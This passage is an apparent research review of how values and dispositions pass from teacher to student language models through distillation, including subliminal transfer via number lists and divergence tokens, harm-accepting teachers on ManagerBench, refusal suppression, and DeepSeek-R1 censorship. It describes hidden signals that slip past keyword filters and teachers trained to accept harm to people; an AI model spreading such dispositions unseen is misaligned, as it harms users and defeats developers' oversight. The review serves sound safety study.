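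Harmful tendencies passed to students too. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which also made it more likely to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This teacher then solved school arithmetic problems step by step, and the researchers kept only correct solutions that a second model judged harmless. Students trained on these solutions gave harmful answers to neutral questions about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for control students. For students trained on the teacher's number lists, the figure was about 10%.

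Putting the number lists in a model's prompt, instead of training the model on them, did not change its favourite animal at all, so the lists don't seem to contain a clue that a model can pick up by reading them.

A theorem in the same paper shows why training can work where reading fails. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step, d, towards its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some text change when its weights change. On that text, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, it moves by a positive multiple of JᵀJd, and

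d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the text is about. The step also makes the student slightly better at whatever the teacher was trained to do, except in the rare case where the dot product of the two steps is zero.

This guarantees which direction the student moves, but not how far. It also covers only a single training step, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out, while real distillation takes hundreds or thousands. It does not apply when the teacher and student start with different weights, because their outputs then differ for many reasons unrelated to the trait. In Cloud and colleagues' tests, students seldom picked up a preference for an animal from numbers generated by a different model. The exception was transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share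 starting weights.

The paper describes its prompts as simplistic and leaves open which complex traits can pass. A Nature Asia press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), describes the traits as simplistic too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that teachers in these experiments always favour the animal in question, so a student that names it more often may have acquired the preference or only the concept. This distinction is crucial for opinions, because a student can bring up immigration more often without taking a side.

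### Opposed teachers and correct answers

The *Imprinting* experiments of Tang and Yen largely avoid this problem by using two teachers with opposite dispositions on the same subject. Both started as Qwen3-32B and were trained to complete the same 22 sentences, one of which begins "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The harm-avoiding teacher learned an ending in which it holds the change until the risk is gone, while the harm-accepting teacher learned one in which it proceeds because two percent is low enough. During training, the researchers also pushed each model's internal activations towards the unwanted ending so that the disposition it learned would hold up under pressure.

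They trained a control teacher on 22 sentences about neutral matters, such as whether to give distances in metres or feet. Such controls are essential because, in an earlier version of the teacher training, a control with no content about harm reproduced 59–68% of the shift towards accepting harm.

The main test was ManagerBench, in which a model acting as an agent for a business chooses between pursuing its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The unaltered Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%. Neither altered teacher differed significantly from the original in general ability or instruction following.

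Each teacher then wrote step-by-step answers to science questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and trained students on those correct answers. The table shows how often the students avoided harm, in per cent.

| Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
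| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The gaps between students of the opposed teachers, 27.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 23.5 for Granite, were each the largest of three training runs. The other two runs gave 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The averages, 23 and 20 points, are a fairer summary and still amount to 74% and 62% of the gap between the teachers.

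In all three rows, the students of the two opposed teachers fall on opposite sides of the unaltered teacher's student. If distillation had passed on only the concept of harm, both students should have moved in the same direction.

Ministral and Granite avoided harm more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than before distillation. Training on solutions from the unaltered Qwen3-32B raised harm avoidance in every student, while the harm-accepting teacher's solutions raised it less or, in one case, lowered it slightly. A developer who tested Granite only before and after distillation might have concluded that the harm-accepting teacher had made it safer.

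A second set of teachers, built from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, had weaker effects. The opposed teachers were 26.8 points apart, almost as far as the Qwen pair, but the gap between their students was only 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. A shared developer doesn't seem to help, since Ministral comes from the same company as these teachers and shifted less than the Qwen student.

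Tang and Yen also tested compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and found that students' compliance did not vary consistently with their teacher. They take this as a sign that the transfer is specific to the targeted disposition. But the teachers had hardly any difference in compliance to pass on, since the harm-accepting Qwen teacher complied with 5.5% of HarmBench requests and the harm-avoiding one with 5.0%.

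A student can pick up a change in its teacher's refusal behavior even when it trains only on the teacher's answers to harmless questions. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusal in a teacher by altering its activations, then trained copies of the original model on such answers. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Its student complied with 60%, compared with 6% for a control student, so it had taken on (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 61%, of the change. With Llama-2, a teacher that complied with 45% of harmful requests produced a student that complied with only 5%, but the student's rate rose sharply, to 25%, once the teacher's reached 94%. A student's earlier training may therefore prevent it from picking up a moderate change in the teacher,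 but not an extreme one.

### Divergence tokens

The two Qwen teachers solved the same problems correctly and without mentioning safety, so Tang and Yen looked for places where their wording differed. At every position in each solution, they recorded each teacher's most likely next token. They called a token in the solution a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the solution predicted it and the other teacher predicted a different one.

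About 2% of positions qualified as divergence tokens, and most seem unrelated to harm. The most common were articles, punctuation and mathematical symbols. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's solutions and never in the harm-avoiding teacher's. The word "hold" was one in 39% of its appearances in the harm-avoiding teacher's solutions and never in the other's. Neither teacher's forty most frequent divergence tokens included a word related to harm or safety, so a filter that searches for such words would have missed all of these.

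To test whether these positions matter, Tang and Yen trained new students, leaving these positions out of the training signal. For other students, they left out the same number of randomly chosen positions. The table gives the percentage-point gap in harm avoidance between students of the opposed teachers.

| Positions left out | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Random | 27.1 | 26.1 |
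| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

Masking the divergence tokens reduced the gap by 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and 64% for Granite, compared with masking random tokens. Accuracy on new science questions did not change significantly. The Granite result is convincing because its gap of 9.5 points after masking is far below the smallest gap in its three ordinary runs. The Qwen result is less convincing because its gap of 19.6 points is within the 18.7 to 27.7 range of its ordinary runs, so some or all of the drop could be variation between runs.

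Masking had a stronger effect in experiments with number lists, where it removed most of the transfer. Worked solutions can evidently carry a disposition in other ways. A divergence token marks only a change in the teacher's first choice. Because the teachers wrote their solutions with some randomness, smaller differences in probability could also have affected the text over millions of tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured such differences directly in text from a Qwen model with a preference for owls. In a typical sequence, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total difference in likelihood between biased and neutral prompts, and the remaining third was spread thinly over the rest.

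In some models, number frequencies alone can carry much of the disposition. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The artificial lists had no order or pattern, yet they produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, a family of small research models, and only 5–36% in OLMo, another research family.

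### Attempts to remove the disposition

If word choice carries a disposition, having another model reword the solutions might remove it. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained students paraphrase the Qwen teachers' solutions, then trained all three on each set of paraphrases. In all nine combinations of paraphraser and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm significantly more often than the student of the harm-accepting one. The gap was 3.7 points when Ministral learned from its own paraphrases and 26.5 points when Qwen2.5-7B learned from Granite's.

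The choice of paraphrasing model also affected the student. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 18.6 points more often than before training when it learned from the unaltered teacher's solutions as paraphrased by Granite, and 14.5 points less often when Ministral paraphrased the same solutions. This 33-point difference is larger than any gap that the opposed teachers produced in the same student, so a developer who uses a second model to clean up a teacher's text is in effect adding a second teacher.

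Later safety training also had mixed results. Tang and Yen trained students of the unaltered and harm-accepting teachers on 5,000 preference pairs of safer and less safe answers. The gap between the two students shrank only from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite. The harm-accepting teacher's Granite student rose from 28.1% harm avoidance to 65.5%, well above the other student's starting level. It also became more cautious when only property was at risk, taking the practical option in 75% of such cases instead of 93%.

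Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers to the same prompts made all four students worse, which closed most of the gap. Each avoided harm in fewer than 8% of scenarios and complied with at least 60% of HarmBench requests.

### Shared and different starting models

Researchers disagree about whether teacher and student must share a starting model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student trained on number lists from OLMo named the target animal no more often than before, for all three animals tested. An OLMo student trained on lists from Qwen changed little, naming the dog 13.2% of the time, up from 11.9%. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill, using a teacher that had become very good at counting letters. A copy of the teacher's base model improved at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, but the skill did not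 transfer to a student from the Nemotron family, which scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

Other experiments found weak transfer. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists of numbers from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. After training, the Llama student named the cat in a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while the Qwen student named it in 57–80%.

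Tang and colleagues varied the properties shared by teacher and student one at a time in experiments with Pythia models. When teacher and student began from the same model, 97% of students were more likely to name the target animal than any control student, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% were, typically by less than one point. A shared starting model is therefore not necessary for transfer, but with number lists, transfer is much weaker without one.

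The *Imprinting* results suggest that ordinary prose transfers a disposition better than number lists do. The contrast is clearest for Ministral-8B. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the number experiment and found a clear effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral, even though the Ministral student learned from a copy of itself. Yet the same Ministral model shifted by 15 points between Tang and Yen's opposed Qwen teachers, so a model that picks up almost nothing from number lists may still pick up a disposition from another model's explanations.

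Replications with number lists have often failed in other models too. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models when a prompt gave the teacher its preference. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1. They trace the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their Qwen experiments, transfer was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

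Transfer also depended on the system prompt. After training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without one. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

That paper's title is too strong, because Tang and colleagues later observed transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights. Its warning still applies to *Imprinting*, where every student was trained with LoRA. Many commercial students are trained far more heavily, and we don't yet know whether a harm-accepting teacher would influence them as much.

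### Text, scores and the direction of the loss

A disposition can transfer even in on-policy distillation, where the student never trains on text the teacher wrote. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made teachers give bad answers to one kind of request, such as medical advice, and then used them to train copies of the original model on harmless prompts. On-policy training passed on more of the bad behaviour than fine-tuning on the teacher's text did, and about as much as matching the teacher's full probabilities.

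Tang and Yen found the opposite. Their on-policy gaps were 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite, less than half the gaps from training on the same teachers' text. The results may disagree because Askin and colleagues' students shared the teacher's starting model and Tang and Yen's did not. Tang and Yen also trained their on-policy students with a learning rate ten times lower. Neither study shows which channel is stronger in general.

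Askin and colleagues could also vary the teacher and the text it scored independently. When they kept the same teacher but changed the text, for example to mathematics problems, the student picked up a different amount of bad behaviour. Where that behaviour appeared depended on the teacher. A teacher that had learned to give bad advice affected its student's advice on other topics more than its student's summaries on the same topic. If opinions behave similarly, a student might show its teacher's lean when giving advice but show little of it when summarising the news.

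The direction of the KL divergence may offer a narrow defence against transfer. Piskorz and colleagues instructed a teacher to reason in Spanish and checked which language its students used after distillation. Students trained on their own text with reverse KL largely kept to English. With teacher-written text, forward KL or both, they switched almost completely to Spanish. The researchers suspect that once a student has begun a sentence in English, even a teacher instructed to use Spanish assigns a high probability to continuing in English. Reverse KL penalises a student only for text to which the teacher assigns a low probability, so it puts little pressure on the student to switch.

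This doesn't protect against dispositions in general, since they still transferred in the on-policy experiments with harmful answers and harm avoidance, which also used reverse KL. Tang and colleagues used it too, and found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the student almost never tried Spanish, but already made both harmful and harmless choices some of the time, so the teacher's scores could shift it toward one or the other. Most opinions are probably more like the second case, because a student that sometimes supports a policy and sometimes opposes it gives the teacher answers to reinforce on either side.

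### Favourite animals, harm avoidance and cultural stances

Transfer depends on the type of trait, and results for animal preferences may not predict how opinions transfer. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. After training on number lists from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for a control student. Qwen students of such teachers also became less likely to decline questions about politicians. In contrast, students named the elephant, dog and tiger less often after training on lists from teachers that favoured them. The researchers suggest that models represent politically loaded names more distinctively, but they didn't test this.

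Naming a favourite politician differs from holding a position on policy, and each of these teachers was instructed to favour one thing. Harm avoidance is closer to a cultural stance because it requires choosing between two things people value, much as the World Values Survey asks respondents to rank maintaining order against protecting free speech. It also has the same measurement problems. Before any distillation, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 34.9% of scenarios when the prompt asked it to reason first and in 16.8% when it answered directly. That 18-point difference is more than twice the on-policy gap between opposed teachers.

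A released model's cultural defaults also originate differently from the traits implanted in experiments. Experimenters give a teacher one strong trait and leave the rest of it alone, so the texts of the two teachers being compared differ in few other ways, whereas a Chinese and an American model differ in many. These models' cultural leanings come from pretraining text, and may leave a weaker trace in a solution to a chemistry problem than a newly trained disposition does.

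How a teacher acquired a preference can affect how much of it transfers, even when the teacher expresses it just as strongly. Tang and colleagues trained Pythia teachers to prefer bears using invented documents. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers' preference about the same but substantially reduced how much of it their students picked up. Two teachers with identical survey scores could therefore pass on different amounts of their values.

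The known transfer rates vary too widely to predict how much of a teacher's cultural values a student will adopt. Students took on 2–13% of the difference between teachers in the opinion-poll experiment and 62–74% in the strongest harm-avoidance pairings. Cultural stances resemble the poll questions in content, but a commercial student model usually learns from long explanations like those in the harm-avoidance experiment.

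## What else in training changes a model's survey answers?

Almost any further training can change how a model answers opinion questions. A student's answers may shift because of the prompts in its training data, the language of the text, a later stage of training or chance. Without a control student, a researcher would attribute all of these changes to the teacher.

### Ordinary instruction data

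*Value Drifts* gives the most detailed record of such changes. Bhatia and colleagues tested models on 550 open questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They drew the questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o labelled the stance of the models' answers, and the researchers agreed with 92% of the 100 labels they checked by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases, so the choice of classifier probably matters little.

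They measured both the size of each drift and its drift time. Drift time is the share of a training stage's steps that pass before a stance's probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. A drift time of 0.09 means that nearly all the change happened in the first 9% of the stage's steps.

The researchers fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and the models' stances often changed very early in training. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama was trained on WildChat, its neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The same model became more supportive instead, by 0.15, when trained on Alpaca. These shifts matched the stances in the datasets. Among examples related to the test questions, GPT-4o labelled 72.3% of WildChat's as neutral and 67% of Alpaca's as supportive.

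This contrast could come from the teachers, the prompts or the number of training examples. GPT-3.5 wrote WildChat's answers, and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, wrote Alpaca's. WildChat's prompts came from real users, some of whom wanted to argue about politics, while text-davinci-003 generated Alpaca's tasks from 175 human-written examples. WildChat also supplied over five times as many training examples (255,751 against 46,801). To isolate the teacher's effect, a researcher would need to have both OpenAI models answer both sets of prompts, then train one student on each of the four resulting datasets, using the same number of answers for each.

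Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's "neutral" examples and classed 62% as refusals and 38% as balanced discussion, so their models may mostly have learned to decline. That would be a change in willingness to answer more than a change of opinion.

Fine-tuning can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed Llama 3.1 70B through the stages of Tulu 3, a published training recipe. At each stage, the model answered six World Values Survey questions in the role of real respondents from 12 countries, working from a description of about 60 words for each person. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the respondents' answers. The ratio was 1.22 for the base model and 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning, and it stayed at about 0.6 after each of the two later stages.

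After fine-tuning, the ratio fell less for five rich Western countries (from 1.21 to 0.81) than for the other seven (from 1.22 to 0.43). A student could therefore become worse at portraying the range of opinion in Nigeria without learning anything about Nigeria from its teacher. Part of the drop may come from the prompt format, because the base model received a plain-text prompt and the later versions received a chat prompt.

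### Preference training

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues tried three ways of learning from such pairs. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a reward model on the pairs, then trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving far from its starting point. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, and SimPO is a simpler variant of DPO that stops adjusting the model once the better answer is ahead by a set margin.

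Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, causes "minimal to no value drift". They think this is because the two answers in each pair usually take the same stance and differ in style. To test this, they had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and always marked the same side as better. The table shows how the probability of a stance on immigration changed.

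| Method | UltraFeedback (support) | Supportive answers preferred (support) | Opposing answers preferred (oppose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.02 |

The explanation fits DPO well but not the other two methods. Those increased support more when trained on ordinary data than on data designed to increase it, perhaps because UltraFeedback, the ordinary data, had over six times as many pairs. The word "minimal" is also too weak, since SimPO's 0.18 is larger than the 0.15 that fine-tuning on Alpaca produced, and SimPO increased support by 0.27 on climate change.

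PPO may also change a model's answers more than the table suggests. For models first fine-tuned on Alpaca, the paper's appendix reports that opposition to immigration rose by 0.37 when PPO favoured opposing answers. The appendix's figures need checking, though, because their magnitudes are identical for a Llama and a Qwen model.

A formula shows why the stance gap between paired answers should matter. Suppose a model chooses between two stances, and training maximises reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting model. From the general solution that Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out, it follows that

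new odds = old odds × exp(β · Δr)

where Δr is the difference in reward between the stances, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If both stances earn the same reward, the odds stay where they were. With β · Δr = 3, a model that started at 50% ends at 95%, while one that started at 1% only reaches 17%. The stances a model brings from fine-tuning therefore limit what preference training can do, unless the reward gap is large or the penalty weak.

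Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of each of Hofstede's six dimensions, such as individualism over collectivism. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning all made the models increasingly favour that side, even on questions about work and family, which the training data left out. The models also became harder to steer towards the opposite side with a prompt, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer expressed it. In a survey that uses personas, researchers could mistake this loss of skill for a change in values.

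Evidence from other tests is mixed on how much training after supervised fine-tuning matters. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the stereotype score of OLMo 2 1B was 0.591 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.599 after DPO and 0.594 after further reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that two Gemini models with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the finished models on safety tests, but it doesn't extend the claim to other model families. By contrast, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that DPO raised the rate at which Tülu 3 8B sided with a user's stated opinion from 84.8% to 92.0%. Dierking and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that preference training can also turn a slight majority view among annotators into a strong preference for that view in the model.

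A study of distillation needs to test the student immediately after it learns from the teacher. If a developer tests only the finished model, preference training may also have shifted its answers.

### The language and subject of the text

An early study of how fine-tuning changes a model's answers to the World Values Survey suggests that the content of the training text may matter less than one would expect. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) used the fill-in-the-blank method of Arora and colleagues to put 237 survey questions in 13 languages to mT5, a small multilingual model from before the chatbot era. Between tests, they fine-tuned it on sentences from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian, or on English news articles.

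Training on only 2,000 sentences changed many of the survey answers. Wikipedia and news text changed 7–35% of them, depending on the languages involved, and religious text changed 9–43%. Reuters, which the researchers had chosen as politically neutral, tended to change more answers than the left-leaning New Yorker or the right-leaning Fox News.

When the model was tested in a given language, its answers to the same questions tended to shift regardless of which language it had been trained on. On average, only 14% of the shifts were unique to one training language. If the researchers had trained the model only on Korean, they could have attributed every shift to Korean, even though most of those shifts also occurred after training on another language. Questions where the model only slightly preferred one answer over another would produce this pattern, because those answers flip easily. However,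 the direction of change sometimes depended on the training language. Training on the Bible in Farsi often moved the model's overall profile of answers differently from training on it in the other three languages.

Choenni and colleagues also estimated which training sentences had most influenced each shift. The religious texts were translations of one another, so if meaning caused a shift, the same verses should have been influential in every language. Fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences matched across languages. The researchers take this as a sign that meaning might not be the main cause, although methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data are uncertain.

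Later work used larger models and changed their answers deliberately. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) used English data to bring models' answers closer to those of particular cultures, then also asked the survey questions in those cultures' languages. The answers generally moved closer in those languages too. Qwen2.5 7B improved only in those languages, so testing it in English alone would have missed the change.

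Given these results, the control student for a teacher that writes in Korean should learn from Korean text of the same length and kind. An English control would make any effect of the language look like inheritance from the teacher. This is a particular risk for regional models trained on local text.

### Students that learn from themselves

One way to estimate the effect of fine-tuning itself is to train a model on its own answers. In theory this should do almost nothing. If p(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, the average push from its own answers is

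Σ p(y) · ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. In practice a model can still change, since it trains on a limited sample of answers and developers often filter that sample or draw it at a low temperature.

*LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024), an early study of properties that students pick up unintentionally, included both models trained on their own answers and models trained on another model's. Llama 2 7B and Mixtral each answered the 52,000 Alpaca prompts, and Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral were trained separately on each set of answers, so two of the six combinations were self-trained. The study tested social bias, toxicity and writing style, but did not use survey questions.

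Students that learned from a different model sometimes wrote answers more than twice as long as before, while the self-taught models' answers became slightly shorter, so the added length came from the other model's text. Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six students, which must include at least one self-taught model. Shimabucoro and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that fine-tuning on ordinary tasks makes models forget some of their safety training. Without the self-taught models for comparison, each increase in toxicity would have looked like the teacher's influence.

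Students did not always move towards their teachers. Some became less biased after learning from a more biased model. Llama 2 13B's bias score on disability rose from 7.71% to 13.88% after it learned from a smaller model in the same family, but the rise alone doesn't show that the smaller model's bias caused it. Later experiments with opposed teachers, including those by Liu and colleagues, provided a way to test this.

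*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "inheritance" in a different sense, because its main design trains a model on its own outputs rather than a separate teacher's. For the cultural tests, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,833 examples. The model itself had written 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the answers, under instructions designed to bring out various kinds of bias, and the rest were human answers from GlobalOpinionQA. The model trained only on human answers served as a control for fine-tuning.

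They then tested the models on practical tasks in Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish contexts. Even small shares of model-written text made the models worse at tasks closely tied to group bias, such as detecting misogyny. On less closely related tasks, shares of 10% and 20% generally helped. In stories, negative adjectives became more common for Arabic culture at shares of 20% and 50%, and less common for Spanish culture. Because they didn't repeat the survey questions, we can't tell from these tests whether the models' opinions also changed.

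Li and colleagues also repeated the cycle over several rounds, for gender bias only. Each round mixed 3,600 new human-written professional biographies with model-written ones, which made up half the set. Over the rounds, the salaries that the model recommended rose for men and fell for women, and its accuracy at identifying people's professions eventually fell for both. Yet when the team trained GPT-4o-mini once on a much larger mixture, its recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women. Repetition can evidently amplify a bias, but the direction depends on the model, and the experiment does not show whether survey answers would drift in the same way down a chain of students.

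### Unexpected associations and random seeds

Training a model on a narrow subject can change its answers on distant ones. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes one model trained to favour teams from coastal areas of the United States and another trained to favour southern teams. The researchers expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' answers to nine political questions changed, but the researchers found no clear reason why they changed as they did.

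*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports that training GPT-4.1 on 200 factually defensible answers about economics with a right-wing slant made it more opposed to environmental regulation. A distillation set of several thousand academic questions could easily contain 200 about economics. If it did, the student might shift because of what the answers argue, without any hidden signal. Removing such examples may not prevent this, as Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that filtering unwanted traits out of fine-tuning data often works poorly.

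Some changes come only from the random seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) repeats each fine-tuning run with three seeds to separate this noise from real differences in bias. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 among copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on the same data with the same settings, partly because the test sampled their answers at random. If one of those copies had been the student and another the control, a difference of up to 0.09 would have looked like something the student inherited from its teacher.

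## What do surveys of released models show about inherited cultural values?

For most released models, outsiders can't train a control student, and they often don't know which model, if any, served as the teacher. They can still give related models the same survey and compare the answers. The comparison is hard to interpret because models with no known connection often give similar answers too.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

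The most promising released family is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025 with six distilled students of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Four started as Qwen models and two as Llama models. The teacher, the starting models and the students are all public, so a researcher could survey them all and train a control student to complete the comparison. A limited search found no study that gave the World Values Survey (WVS), GlobalOpinionQA or a moral questionnaire to both R1 and its students.

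Researchers have surveyed the teacher, R1, but not its distilled students. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) put 144 World Values Survey questions to R1 and seven other models. Each model gave a percentage for every answer option, and the researchers used the OpinionQA formula to score how closely its answers matched those of people in 66 countries and regions. R1 was closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and furthest from Egypt (0.786). Its score for China was 0.817, compared with 0.815 for GPT-4, 0.824 for Llama 3 70B and 0.827 for Qwen2.5 72B.

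On this measure, R1 has no distinctively Chinese profile to pass on, and a student built from Llama could match its teacher's score even if distillation had not changed its values. However, a model that writes out percentages may be estimating public opinion instead of expressing a stance. The study also tested a May 2025 update of R1, whereas the six students learned from the January version.

Results from other tests of this family are no easier to combine. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) found no significant difference between DeepSeek's models and Qwen, GPT-4o or Llama in how well they imitated American and Chinese survey respondents. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gave R1 the Defining Issues Test, which scores how people reason about moral dilemmas. R1 scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese, against about 56 and 49 for GPT-4, but there are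 no student scores to compare with these. *MoVa* (2025) tested how well the 8-billion-parameter Llama student recognised moral foundations in text. The student did worst of the models tested, probably in part because it often ignored the required output format. The test also measures whether a model can recognise an appeal to loyalty, for example, rather than whether it values loyalty.

Only one comparison has tested R1 and all six students on the same questions, and it concerns censorship. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions on topics sensitive in China, keeping only those that R1 censored and that three other models, including a Llama model, did not flag as unsafe. R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases, and refused outright in the rest. The students each gave a stock answer or a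 refusal to between 15 and 30 of the questions (0.15% to 0.30%).

R1's 100% censorship rate was guaranteed because the questions were chosen from those it censored. That selection doesn't explain the gap, though, because on a fresh set of questions R1 censored more than 90% of those in 86 of 96 topics.

The students could have learned this behaviour easily. Naseh and colleagues added a few of R1's stock answers about Taiwan to a distillation set of 1,000 examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the result. With ten such answers, the student censored 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it censored 95.5%, and its mathematics and science scores barely changed. The released students learned from about 800,000 examples, and the most likely reason they don't censor is that very few of those examples showed R1 censoring. R1's very strong habit of censoring apparently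 did not pass to students through its answers on other subjects, at least when their starting models differed from R1's.

This doesn't settle whether the students took on R1's stance. If a student reasons at length about Taiwan and then sides with Beijing in its own words, its answer counts as uncensored. The results also depend heavily on how censorship is defined. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 on 646 sensitive topics and counted only errors and empty replies as outright censorship, which it found on just 12. It contrasts this with an earlier study that found far more censorship in R1's Qwen students. Going by those figures, the students censor more than their teacher, the reverse of what Naseh and colleagues found.

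Developers can deliberately distil survey stances into a model. In *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025), models wrote their own training answers using cultural norms drawn from the WVS, and learning from these answers brought them closer to the intended culture. The teacher was the same model with extra instructions, so the result is weak evidence about what R1's students picked up by accident.

### Indian models and American opinion

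Models built for one country are another place to look for inherited values, because their developers want them to differ from the global models they often start from. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) tested six models made for Indian languages and six global ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map 100 times, using ten prompts.

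No model landed in the same quarter of the map as India. When the models were asked the questions in plain English, the United States was closer to India on the map than any of the six Indian models was. The closest Indian model was Sarvam-M, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 3.1 24B, and the original Mistral was even closer to India.

The researchers also used 94 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question they calculated

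tilt = [Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)] / [1 − Sim(India, US)]

where Sim is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. A model's distances to two countries can't differ by more than the distance between the countries themselves, so the tilt always lies between −1 (fully American) and 1 (fully Indian). Sarvam-M averaged −0.22, a stronger American tilt than Mistral's. With the plain prompt, no model leaned significantly towards India.

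A model can tilt toward American opinion without reproducing it. When asked about military rule, 30% of Indians called it very good and 17% very bad, while 63% of Americans called it very bad. Sarvam-M leaned the same way as Americans but much more strongly, giving "very bad" a probability of 98%.

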